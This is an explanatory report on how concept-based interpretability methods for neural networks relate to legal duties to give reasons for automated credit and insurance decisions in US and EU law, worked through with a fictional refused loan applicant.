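# Concept-based explanations of neural networks and the legal duty to explain automated decisions

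## What has to be explained, and the kinds of explanation

Lenders and insurers use machine learning, software that derives its own rules from past cases, to estimate how risky a customer is. In the United States and the European Union, a company that turns someone down because of such an estimate often owes that person an explanation. But neural networks, a highly flexible type of machine-learning model, contain no written rules that the company could copy into a letter. Concept-based explanation is a family of methods for using ordinary terms, such as "irregular income" or "damaged roof", to describe what happens inside a network.

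### An invented refusal

A fictional lender asks every applicant for 24 months of bank transactions. One applicant, a freelance photographer, has about 1,800 of them. Each record holds a date, an amount and a short description. One shows 43.10 spent at a supermarket on a Tuesday in March. The lender feeds the records into a neural network, which outputs one number, her estimated probability of default. Her score is 0.27. The lender refuses every applicant who scores above 0.20, so it refuses her.

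No single transaction accounts for this. Removing the supermarket purchase barely changes the score, and the same is true of almost every other transaction. A loan officer reading the statements would still notice several problems. The applicant's income is irregular, with five months in which no client paid. She often overdraws the account. Her card debt is rising, judging by the monthly interest charge, which has grown from about 15 to about 90. None of these three descriptions appears in the data the lender gave the network.

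Real banks run systems much like this one. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes a network at the digital bank Nubank that predicts whether a customer will default after a credit limit increase. It receives each transaction as a few codes (money in or out, one of 21 amount ranges, month, day, weekday) plus the text of the description. Nubank uses it for every customer in one of its markets, more than 100 million people. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar model at Revolut, whose uses include credit scoring. Revolut trained it on 24 billion events from 26 million users, according to *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on cash-flow forecasting for business loans.

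The fictional lender uses only raw transactions, while Nubank combines them with 291 conventional inputs, such as credit bureau scores. These conventional inputs still matter a good deal. In one of Nubank's tests, a standard measure of how well the scores rank defaulters above other customers fell by 2.83 percent without the conventional inputs, but by only 0.96 percent without the raw transactions.

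### Layers, activations and weights

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The software first turns the transactions into numbers. A layer takes a list of numbers and produces a new list, the next layer takes that list and produces another, and the last layer produces the score. Each number in a layer's output comes from one unit, or neuron. The unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero if it is not:

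a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

With inputs of 2 and 3, weights of 0.5 and −0.2 and a constant of 0.1, the unit outputs 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5. The list of numbers that a layer computes for a given input is its activation. (Transformers, the type of network that Nubank and Revolut use, add further operations, but they too hand lists of numbers from layer to layer.)

The weights are learned in training rather than chosen by hand. As Mostowy (2020) describes in *Explaining Opaque AI Decisions, Legally*, the software runs past cases through the network, compares each output with the correct one, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this until accuracy stops improving. The weights then stay fixed, so they are the same for every applicant, while the activations differ from one applicant to the next.

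The lender could, in principle, print its model's weights and post them to the photographer. Nubank's larger model has about 330 million of these adjustable numbers in 24 layers, which would fill 330,000 pages at a thousand to the page. The printout would be complete, and with enough time anyone could recompute her score from it. She still would not know why the lender refused her, partly because an applicant it approved would get the same pages.

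Her activations would at least be specific to her, but they are unlabelled numbers. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on the inner workings of networks, that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the lender's network might be highly active for both late client payments and airline tickets. Dividing the network into larger parts, such as whole layers, does not produce readable pieces either. Good results do not show what a network relies on. Mostowy describes an image network that won a competition before researchers noticed that it detected boats by the presence of water.

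According to Agence Europe's *A clear explanation must accompany any decision*, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that merely communicating an algorithm is not enough to explain an automated credit assessment.

### Features and concepts

A feature is one recorded input to a model. A traditional scorecard adds up points for a dozen or so facts about an applicant, and each fact, such as the number of late payments, is a feature. In the fictional lender's network, the features are the dates, amounts and descriptions of 1,800 transactions. *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter by Li, points out two limits of explaining a model through its features. A single feature, such as one pixel of an image, may mean nothing to the reader, and the explanation can't refer to anything outside the list of features.

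A concept is a property that people have a word for and that a network's activations may represent, whether or not it is a feature. The same phrase can name a feature in one model and only a concept in another. "Frequent overdrafts" is a feature if the lender's staff count the overdrafts and enter the count. It is only a concept if the network receives raw transactions and computes something like that count when calculating the score. Nubank's experience shows how lenders can move from the first case to the second. The bank found that the transformer had made some of its hand-made transaction features redundant, and that it could remove 90 percent of those without any loss of performance. Removing features this way saves work, but each one had a name that a refusal letter could have used.

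Researchers do not agree on what a concept is. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) by default defines it as a notion that one can describe in natural language, but also quotes a narrower definition under which a concept must be important to the model's decision. The narrower definition does not suit a loan refusal, because it assumes that the concept mattered to the decision, which is what the applicant wants to find out. When a lender writes "irregular income" in a refusal letter, this involves three separate claims: that the applicant's income was irregular, that the network's activations represented the irregularity, and that this representation raised her risk score. The first can be true while the other two are false, and it is the only one that a loan officer can confirm by reading her bank statements.

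Finding the representation takes extra work because the inputs do not state the concept explicitly. The usual tool, according to *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025), is a probe, a small additional model that learns to recognise a concept from the activations. Such a probe yields a concept activation vector, the direction in a layer's activations that separates examples of a concept from other examples. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, a report by lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) considered this translation into human terms the key technical challenge for legal explanation. They expected few difficulties where the law fixes the relevant terms in advance, because developers can then collect labelled examples and train for those terms, but they expected trouble where the terms emerge only in a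 dispute. As Sharkey and colleagues describe it, concept-based work starts from a list of proposed concepts and looks for parts of the network that match. Such a search will miss the pattern that raised the photographer's score if nobody has proposed a word for it.

### One decision or many, added afterwards or built in

A local explanation covers one decision, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over many. FICO, the company behind the credit scores that many American lenders use, publishes a global explanation. According to Mostowy, payment history makes up 35 percent of the score, amounts owed 30 percent and length of credit history 15 percent. Someone with a spotless payment history learns little from this about why they were refused. Doshi-Velez and colleagues illustrate the difference with two refused borrowers, one of whom the system turns down for payment history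 and the other for insufficient income. For the fictional lender, a global statement that irregular income usually raises the score could be accurate and still be wrong about the photographer.

The other distinction is where the explanation comes from. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run on a trained model. The alternative is a model readable by design, such as a scorecard or a small decision tree. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) separates concept-based methods by whether the concepts take part in the prediction or only serve to analyse a trained model. Concept bottleneck models, networks that first predict named concepts and then decide from those predictions, are readable by design.

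The difference matters to anyone who has to sign the letter, because "too many late payments" names a step in the calculation when it comes from a scorecard, but is only a hypothesis about the calculation, and possibly a false one, when it comes from a post-hoc analysis. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose treating the model and the explanation procedure as two systems and checking how often they agree, including after small changes to the input. Many post-hoc procedures only vary the inputs and observe how the score changes. Methods that probe for concepts also examine the activations, but this extra information does not by itself make their results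 faithful.

A model can also be readable without making sense to people. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, separate models that people cannot understand from those they can understand but whose rules defy intuition. They cite a real scoring system from around 1980 with a short rule whose purpose hardly anyone could explain. The rule gave 39 points to applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 points for six months to almost a year and a half, and 27 points for the next two years. An applicant could not get back to 39 points before seven and a half years at the same address.

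Two post-hoc techniques are already common in credit. One, feature attribution, divides a model's score among its features, for example by Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature is switched from its value in a comparison case to the applicant's value, taken over every possible order of switching the features. This gives a usable ranking for a scorecard with twelve inputs, but for the photographer it gives several thousand tiny shares, including one for the supermarket.

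A counterfactual explanation describes changes to the input that would have changed the decision. For example, the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had made three fewer late payments. If the model's input is raw transactions, the explanation might be a list of forty purchases to delete, which would be correct but useless to the applicant. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, group counterfactuals with the reasons that American lenders give, because both identify particular features that mattered in one decision and differ only in what counts as mattering.

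### Who owes an explanation, and what it is for

A legal duty to explain obliges a company to tell a person something about how it reached a decision about them. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that the law typically requires only modest information: what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases ended differently. Providing this does not require tracing every number through the network, just as a human decision-maker need not report the state of their neurons.

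The duty to explain does not always fall on the company that refused the customer. Under United States credit law, the creditor must give the applicant the principal reasons for its decision, and insurers must send a notice in some situations. In the 2025 European case, a mobile phone operator refused the customer, but Dun & Bradstreet Austria had to explain because it had computed the score. The European Union's AI Act places its duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that a more specific duty in the revised Consumer Credit Directive replaces this one for consumer credit. Member states must apply that directive from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). The United States has no general right to an explanation, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), though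 a Colorado statute on consequential decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that society usually demands an explanation only when there is some reason to suspect an error. Credit law in the United States is more generous in this respect, because a refused borrower is entitled to an explanation even without a reason to suspect an error.

Lawmakers and courts have wanted explanations to serve several purposes, and concept-based explanations serve some better than others. One purpose is to help people correct errors. If the bank has booked a stranger's overdraft fees to the photographer's account, the explanation "frequent overdrafts" would help her find the relevant lines of her statement, but she would find them faster with a list of the transactions.

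Another purpose of an explanation is self-improvement. Selbst and Barocas quote a 1976 Senate report, according to which refused applicants would learn where their credit standing was weak. An applicant who freelances can work on her rising card debt, but irregular income comes with freelancing, and hearing about it may not help her much.

The Court of Justice of the European Union stressed that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025, its press release on the case). The loan officer's vocabulary lets the photographer do this in a way that a table of weights does not, because she can reply that irregular income is not the same as low income and that her yearly earnings cover the repayments twice over.

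The remaining purpose, preventing discrimination, is the hardest for concept-based explanations to serve. The Senate report reasoned that creditors who have to explain themselves are less likely to discriminate. Selbst and Barocas think this requirement catches only the crudest cases, because a lender can honestly cite an innocent-looking factor that is a proxy for race or sex. Doshi-Velez and colleagues add that software can easily infer age, gender or social status from shopping data. The lender has two years of such data. An explanation that covers income, overdrafts and card debt would not reveal such an inference. To detect it, someone would have to add age and gender to the list of concepts and test for them.

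It is unclear whether an explanation in terms of concepts satisfies the legal duty to explain. The sample form that American lenders use for refusals, which Selbst and Barocas reproduce, lists "temporary or irregular employment" and "excessive obligations in relation to income", and both are much closer to the loan officer's words than to a supermarket receipt. But the official interpretation of the same rules, as Shanklin and colleagues quote it, requires reasons that "relate only to those factors actually scored". The fictional lender's network scored transactions. Whether it also scored irregular income depends partly on what happened in its activations and partly on what counts as a factor under the law.

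## Principal reasons in United States credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act determines what counts as a factor. Congress passed it in 1974, at first to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and added a duty to give reasons in 1976. The current text, the U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*, entitles every applicant subject to "adverse action" to a statement of the specific reasons for it. Adverse action includes refusing or revoking credit, changing the terms of existing credit, and declining to lend roughly the amount, or on roughly the terms, requested.

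The word "principal" comes from Regulation B, the detailed rules that implement the act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the main federal agency in charge of these rules. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a lender's statement to be specific and to indicate the principal reason or reasons. Together, the nine official comments on this sentence in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* establish that principal reasons are the main grounds for a refusal and must come from factors the lender actually used.

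The fictional lender must notify the photographer of its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. It can include its reasons in the notice or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, it must answer within 30 days. Businesses with yearly revenue of up to $1 million have nearly the same rights as consumers, so it makes little difference whether she wanted the loan for herself or for her business. Larger businesses get reasons only if they ask in writing.

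### What the letter must contain and what it may leave out

The regulation does not allow the lender to simply write that her score of 0.27 was above the limit of 0.20. A lender may not give as its reason that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or that it followed its internal standards, either of which would be true of everyone it refuses.

Reasons must also accurately describe factors that the lender "actually considered or scored". If the decision was based on a scoring system, only factors scored in that system qualify, and the lender has to name them even if the applicant can't see how they relate to repaying a loan. For example, a lender whose reason was "age of automobile", a factor the CFPB cites, would break the rule by giving a more sensible-sounding reason instead.

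The lender also may not omit any factor that was a principal reason. The regulation sets no number of reasons, although the CFPB advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. On a plain reading, a lender with six reasons of about equal weight must list all six, since the CFPB's remark about four is only advice.

Under the CFPB's comment, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Such a reason can tell the applicant very little. Under the old scoring system that Selbst and Barocas describe, an applicant who had lived at her address for eight months would have scored better if she had lived there for only four. If the lender gave "length of residence" as the reason, she would almost certainly conclude that she had moved too recently.

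The reasons must also come from the part of the process that turned the applicant down. If a scoring system refused her, the letter must give factors scored in that system. If she passed the scoring and a loan officer then refused her, it must give factors the officer reviewed, even if the system had scored the same ones. If her score fell in a borderline range and an officer made the final decision, the letter needs reasons from both. So the fictional lender can't have an officer read the photographer's statements after the refusal and add the officer's impressions to the letter. It could send borderline applications to an officer before deciding. "Irregular income" would then be a factor the officer had reviewed, but the letter would still need reasons from the network.

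### Two ways of choosing reasons

The regulation does not prescribe a method for identifying the principal reasons behind a score, but the CFPB gives two examples. Both measure how far the applicant fell short on each factor. One compares her with applicants whose total score was at or just above the pass mark, and the other compares her with all applicants.

Suppose the fictional lender had once used a scorecard with four features and required at least 178 points to pass. The photographer would have scored 140.

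| Feature | Photographer | Average of applicants who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months without income | 20 | 38 | 40 |
| Overdrafts | 40 | 50 | 62 |
| Card balance | 35 | 47 | 48 |
| Years with the bank | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Total | 140 | 180 | 194 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, the applicant lost the most points for months without income (18), then for her card balance (12) and overdrafts (10). Compared with all applicants, she lost the most for overdrafts (22), then for months without income (20) and her card balance (13). A lender that states two reasons would cite her overdrafts only under the second method, so which reasons count as "principal" depends partly on the comparison group. The CFPB accepts both methods, which fits poorly with its ban on omitting a principal reason.

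Both methods assume that each factor has its own score, as in a scorecard. The network instead turns 1,800 transactions into a single number, and the effect of one transaction can depend on all the others. The CFPB also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of its two examples, but nobody can apply either method as written to the network, so there are no results to compare with a new method's. Algorithms such as Shapley values extend the idea to models of this kind, but the comments do not mention them.

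### The key factors behind a credit score

Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, can require a different list in the same letter. The two laws serve different purposes, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is meant to make lending decisions transparent, while the Fair Credit Reporting Act also covers insurance and employment. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender to disclose that it relied on information from outside the application and its own files. If the lender used a credit score in refusing someone, it must also disclose the score and up to four "key factors" that lowered it, or up to five if one is the number of recent inquiries about the person's credit.

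Suppose the photographer's lender also bought her credit bureau score, 640, and fed it into the network. The lender would then have to report the 640 and its key factors in her letter, perhaps high card balances and a short credit history. Those factors explain the bureau's score but not the network's output of 0.27, which may have depended more on her income. The CFPB says explicitly in its comments that listing the key factors does not satisfy the duty to give specific reasons for the refusal.

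The two lists are easy to confuse because both are short and use similar phrases. The distinction matters more as lenders add raw data to their models. When a lender decides on a bureau score alone, the key factors are nearly the same as the reasons for the decision. But they may cover only a small part of what moved the score at a lender like Nubank, which combines transactions with bureau data.

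### Three draft letters to the photographer

One draft letter gives "transaction history" as the reason, which is accurate because the network scored nothing else. It is arguably also specific enough, since "length of residence" likewise names a factor without saying what was wrong with it. But length of residence is one of several items on a scorecard. Transaction history is everything the lender looked at, so every applicant it refuses could get the same letter.

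Under the CFPB's comments, a lender that refuses someone over a credit report may not simply disclose that it obtained and used the report. If the lender refused because the report showed overdue debts, the letter has to mention the debts. By the same logic, the lender must state what in the applicant's transaction history counted against her, so a draft letter that cites only "transaction history" would probably not comply.

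A second draft lists the four transactions that raised her score most. They are very specific, and the network did score them, but it is hard to call any of them a principal reason. If the largest raised her score by 0.001, the four together account for at most 0.004 of the 0.07 by which it exceeded the limit.

The third draft's reason, "irregular income", is as specific as "temporary or irregular employment" on the government's sample form. The lender should not tick that box as the nearest match. According to the notes to the form, which CustomsMobile reproduces from the Federal Reserve's parallel version of the regulation, ticking a listed reason is not enough if it isn't the factor actually used, and lenders should add their own reasons where the form lacks them. The network was given data on payments into an account but no employment records, so "irregular income" is the better wording.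 Its lawfulness depends on whether the network scored irregular income as a factor.

### Can a concept be a "factor actually scored"?

None of the nine comments settles this. Neither the act's provision on reasons nor § 1002.9 defines "factor", and the comments are written as if either a person reads a file or a system gives points to known items.

On a narrow reading, a factor is something the lender fed into the system. The photographer's factors are then dates, amounts and descriptions, and "irregular income" is an interpretation of them. The rule about "age of automobile" supports this reading because it requires the lender to report an unhelpful factor as it stands. Replacing 1,800 transactions with a phrase that a loan officer would find natural looks like the kind of substitution the rule forbids. The narrow reading is also easier to apply, since anyone can check a model's inputs against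 the records, whereas checking a claim about its activations takes an expert, and experts may disagree.

On a wide reading, a factor is anything the system used to reach the score. The regulation's comments refer to factors "considered or scored", without limiting them to recorded inputs. They also allow summaries as reasons, so a lender can cite "delinquent credit obligations" without listing each missed payment in a credit report. On the narrow reading, "months without income" would, oddly, be a lawful reason if the lender's staff entered the number, but not if the network worked it out and used it in the same way.

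The act entitles every refused applicant to specific reasons and makes no exception for lenders whose models are hard to explain. Supporters of the wide reading can also argue that the narrow one leaves the lender with no letter it can lawfully send, because single transactions are too minor to be principal reasons and "transaction history" is too vague. But in that case the lender may have to use a different model.

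The wide reading seems better, but it requires that the network actually represented the irregularity of her income and scored her higher because of it. Suppose the network instead reacted to her frequent purchases of airline tickets, which many freelancers also make. Her income would still be irregular, but that would not be the reason for her score, so the letter would be inaccurate on either reading. Experiments are needed to determine whether the network used the concept, because the plausibility of the phrase "irregular income" is not evidence that it did.

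The ban on omissions is even harder to meet. Suppose a lender tests for irregular income, overdrafts and rising card debt, and finds that they explain half of the gap between a rejected applicant's score and that of someone who was barely approved. The other half comes from patterns that nobody has named. If one of these mattered more than her overdrafts, as it may have, leaving it out breaks the rule. Listing "other factors" would not help, because that isn't specific. A scorecard avoids this problem because every point belongs to a listed feature.

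### Federal law since 2025

In 2022 the CFPB issued guidance that lenders relying on "complex algorithms" must still give specific reasons, as the American Bar Association's *Adverse Action Notice Compliance Considerations for Creditors That Use AI* recounts. The agency withdrew that guidance, Circular 2022-03, on 12 May 2025, along with Circular 2023-03 on the proper use of the sample forms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

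The withdrawal was part of a mass removal of 67 documents. The CFPB objected to issuing guidance at all, not to any particular document, and announced that it was cutting back its enforcement. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), the statutes, regulations and official comments did not change. NCLC writes for consumers' lawyers and has an interest in stressing continuity, but the text of § 1002.9 supports its account, since it contains no exception for complex models. Lenders therefore have the same duty as before, but they have lost an official explanation of it and face a regulator less inclined to enforce it.

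The CFPB made a larger change on 22 April 2026, when it amended Regulation B to remove the "effects test". Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group, such as women or an ethnic minority, more than others, even if the lender did not intend this. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists adverse action notices among the parts the amendment did not change. The amendment took effect on 21 July 2026, and the National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to strike it down.

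Lenders still may not deliberately use a neutral-looking criterion as a stand-in for a protected trait, according to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. State laws and the Fair Housing Act may also still prohibit unintended discriminatory effects. If a lender uses a concept test and finds a representation of national origin in its network, the finding does not prove that the lender meant to discriminate. But if the lender keeps using the model unchanged, it will find it harder to claim that it was unaware of the representation.

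Regulators will also see fewer reasons for refusal. On 1 May 2026 the CFPB revised its rules on small-business lending data and removed the requirement that lenders report their reasons for denial, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. If the photographer had applied as a business, she would still be entitled to reasons, but no one could use this data any longer to compare them with the reasons other applicants got.

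In November 2026, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. Neither step amends Regulation B or settles what counts as a factor.

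### Colorado from January 2027

Colorado has gone further than the federal government. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies from 1 January 2027 to automated systems that materially influence important decisions, including those on loans and insurance. It replaces a 2024 law that never took effect (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the company using the system must describe in plain language what it decided and what role the system played. It must also tell the person affected how to find out the system's name, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data used, and how to exercise their rights to correction and human review.

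The Colorado Department of Law's August 2026 draft of the implementing rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require companies to disclose principal reasons, which are not in the statute's list of disclosures. If a principal reason rests on an inference from personal data, the company would have to say so, name the inference and identify the data behind it. One example is a job applicant rejected because the system inferred her socioeconomic status from her employment history and location. A company that cannot accurately explain the principal reasons would not comply.

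This clause fits concept-based explanations much better than the federal wording. The lender could tell the photographer in its letter that it inferred irregular income from the dates and amounts of payments into her account. Nobody would have to decide whether the inference was a "factor", because the draft would require both the inference and the data.

Yet the clause would probably not apply to her. Under the draft, a lender that sends the federal notice can skip the state's version of the reasons if it adds the information about the system, the data and her rights. The clause would matter more for decisions that don't require a federal notice, such as the draft's example of a bank that sends a customer's card debt to collections. The statute itself looks stricter, because it accepts a federal notice only if that notice also meets the state's own requirements, including a description of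 the system's role.

The department revised the draft in October and has since adopted final rules. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the final rules cover both activities and set out when a company may decline a request for human review. The final inference clause may differ from the August version, so lenders would need to check its wording before relying on the earlier text. The October draft would also have let consumers obtain a system's score and "other inferences" about them. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that people could use disclosed scores to work out a model's logic.

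Human review may create more demand for concept-based explanations than the letters do. The statute requires a reviewer who can overrule the decision, does not simply defer to the system, and has enough information to understand the "principal factors" behind its output. The company need not reveal the model's weights, but a loan officer reviewing the photographer's case would need more information than the score alone. A list of concepts is an obvious candidate. The photographer may need this review because her right to correction is limited. She could have a stranger's overdraft fees removed from her record, but the statute does not require companies to correct opinions, predictions or scores, and the lender could argue that "irregular income" is an opinion. However, the lender must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

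## Reasons for adverse decisions in insurance law

The United States has no insurance counterpart to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so people whom an insurer turns down or charges more than others have no general federal right to its reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles some of them to a notice, mainly so that they can check their credit file for errors. Any right to reasons comes from state law and depends on the state, the type of policy and the data the insurer used.

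### The federal notice

Section 1681m of Title 15 of the U.S. Code applies when an insurer takes adverse action based at least partly on a consumer report. Such a report comes from a consumer reporting agency, typically a credit bureau, and contains information that bears on matters such as a person's creditworthiness. An insurer takes adverse action when it refuses or cancels a policy, charges more for it or makes its terms worse.

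The insurer must then notify the customer, identify the agency, and explain that the customer has 60 days to get a free copy of the report and can dispute errors in it. It must also state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it. The insurer could give those reasons, but the section does not require it to.

Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, an insurer that used a credit score must disclose the score and its key factors, as a lender must. But the act defines a credit score as a number that someone who makes or arranges loans uses to predict credit behaviour, such as default. Insurers often use an insurance score instead, which predicts claims from credit data. A literal reading of the definition excludes insurance scores, so the customer may get neither the score nor its key factors.

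The federal duty may not apply at all to data from other sources. If a lender refuses a consumer because of information from someone other than a consumer reporting agency, the consumer can ask what kind of information it was. Insurance customers have a similar right only when the information came from one of the insurer's affiliates. An insurer that buys roof photographs from an unrelated company therefore owes no federal notice for using them, unless that company counts as a consumer reporting agency.

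### When a premium counts as increased

A first-time customer has no earlier premium to compare with the one on offer, so it is unclear what counts as a higher charge. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Safeco Insurance Co. of America et al. v. Burr et al* (2007) settled the question for the federal notice. GEICO, one of the insurers in the case, used credit scores to decide which of its subsidiaries would cover an applicant and at what price. It sent a notice only if the applicant would have paid less with a "neutral" score, calculated without credit history. Ajene Edo would have received the same offer with a neutral score, so GEICO did not send him one. He sued, and the appeals court sided with him because he would have paid less with a better credit score.

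The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that a first premium can count as an increase, but only if the credit report was a necessary condition of the higher price. The insurer has to compare the actual premium with what it would have charged had it ignored the applicant's credit score. At renewal, it compares the new premium with the previous one instead.

Suppose the photographer applies for car insurance. The insurer would charge her 800 a year with excellent credit and 1,000 with neutral credit.

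| Situation | Premium | Compared with | Notice due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New policy, poor credit | 1,100 | 1,000 (neutral credit) | Yes |
| New policy, fairly good credit | 950 | 1,000 (neutral credit) | No |
| Renewal at the same price | 1,100 | 1,100 (last year) | No |
| Renewal after her credit worsens | 950 | 800 (last year) | Yes |

The second row contains a loophole. If the credit bureau has mixed a stranger's debts into her file, her correct premium might be 800. She would then be paying 150 too much and would get no notice that might lead her to discover the error. The Court acknowledged this but thought the alternative was worse, because insurers would have to notify everyone who missed the best rate and people would treat the notices as junk mail. Justices Stevens and Ginsburg did not join this part of the opinion. Oregon has since chosen the comparison that the Court rejected.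 Under the Oregon Administrative Rules, a new customer is due a notice whenever a more favourable credit history would have meant a lower rate.

An insurer that sets prices from a table can easily make the neutral comparison by leaving out the credit column. A neural network that combines credit data with everything else needs something in place of the missing data. The insurer might use the average customer's credit data, or train a second network without any. If the first method gives 1,000 and the second 1,060, a customer who pays 1,050 is due a notice under the first method but not the second. Either way, the insurer only has to compare two prices, without knowing what happens inside the network, so concept-based methods don't help here.

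### Two kinds of state law

The state laws closest to the credit duty follow a privacy model act from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate. A model act has no force until a state enacts it, as Illinois did in the Illinois Compiled Statutes' *Reasons for Adverse Underwriting Decisions*. This section entitles customers to "the specific reason or reasons for the adverse underwriting decision". The insurer can give its reasons at once or tell the customer they are available on request. If it does the latter, the customer has 90 business days to ask, and the insurer has 21 business days to answer.

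The answer must also include "the specific items of personal and privileged information that support those reasons" and the names of the institutions that supplied them. There are exceptions for suspected fraud, and the insurer may send medical details to a doctor the customer chooses. Regulation B does not require supporting data. If a bank had booked a stranger's overdraft fees to the photographer's account, a lender could write only "frequent overdrafts" in its letter, while an Illinois insurer that relied on the fees would have to show her the entries if she asked. However, the Illinois section has no equivalent of Regulation B's ban on leaving out a principal reason, and it includes no suggested method for choosing reasons.

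The other kind of law covers only credit data. It follows the *Model Act Regarding Use of Credit Information in Personal Insurance* (2025) from the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an organisation of state lawmakers. NCOIL first adopted the model in 2002 and readopted it in November 2025. The Louisiana Department of Insurance counts 28 states with laws or regulations that follow it.

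The New York Insurance Law's *Adverse action notification* requires an insurer that takes adverse action based on credit information to give "a description of up to four factors that were the primary influences". The insurer may not write "poor credit history", "poor credit rating" or "poor insurance score". However, the statute automatically accepts standardized explanations from credit bureaus and other vendors. A New York insurer can therefore comply by copying a vendor's stock phrase, whereas a lender that ticks the nearest match on the federal sample form does not comply. This gives the insurer little incentive to find out what its own network did with the vendor's score.

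Arizona has both kinds of law. The Arizona Revised Statutes' *Reasons for adverse underwriting decisions* requires a specific reason for any adverse underwriting decision, along with the data behind it. If an insurance score led to the decision, the statute also requires up to four factors.

NCOIL's model act also prohibits insurance scores that use certain characteristics, including income, gender, address and religion, "as a factor". Like Regulation B, it does not define "factor". An insurer might feed credit files into a network and find, by testing for concepts, that the network has inferred customers' incomes and charges poorer ones more. Companies may favour counting inferred concepts as factors because this lets them write readable letters. Here, that reading would let the insurer truthfully cite "low income", but the letter would be evidence that it had used a prohibited factor. If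 only recorded inputs count, the insurer has not broken the ban, but it can't cite income as a reason.

### What insurance supervisors require

Regulators have added rules specifically for AI. Most of these require insurers to test and document their systems and show the results to the state, but they do little for the customer.

In July 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services issued Circular Letter 2024-7, which sets out what it expects of insurers that use AI or external consumer data to accept and price customers. According to *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* (Alvarez, Baysinger et al., 2024), an insurer must give a customer specific reasons for an adverse decision, including the source of the information behind it. The insurer must also disclose whether it uses AI and external data, and explain that the customer can request the specific data that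 led to the decision. It cannot justify a vague answer by saying that a vendor's algorithm is proprietary. Leaving out the required information could count as an unfair trade practice, according to Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024).

Alston & Bird's *NYDFS Issues Final Circular Letter Guidance on Use of AI in Insurance* quotes the letter, which calls for "details about all information" on which the insurer based its decision. For a network with thousands of inputs, a literal answer would be the customer's whole file. The customer could check the file for errors but would not learn which entries mattered to the decision.

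The letter imposes more extensive duties towards the supervisor. An insurer must check whether a system has disproportionate adverse effects on protected groups, both before using it and regularly afterwards. If the insurer finds such effects, it needs a legitimate reason for them and must still search for a less discriminatory alternative at least once a year. It must also keep an inventory of its AI systems, describe how each one works, and show these records to the department on request.

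Concept-based explanations suit one of these duties well. As Alvarez and colleagues describe it, insurers must be able to explain a logical relationship between the variables in a model and the customer's risk. For a network that reads photographs, the variables are pixels, and the brightness of one pixel has no logical relationship to storm damage. Missing shingles do have one, so an insurer that could show that its network relies on them would have a sensible explanation to give the department, even if it never gave one to a customer.

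The NAIC's model bulletin on AI, adopted in December 2023, is almost entirely about supervision. It tells insurers to maintain a written governance programme and lists the documents that regulators may request. It does not change customers' rights to reasons under existing state law. About half of the states had adopted it in full or in part by April 2026, according to *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* (Hilton, 2026).

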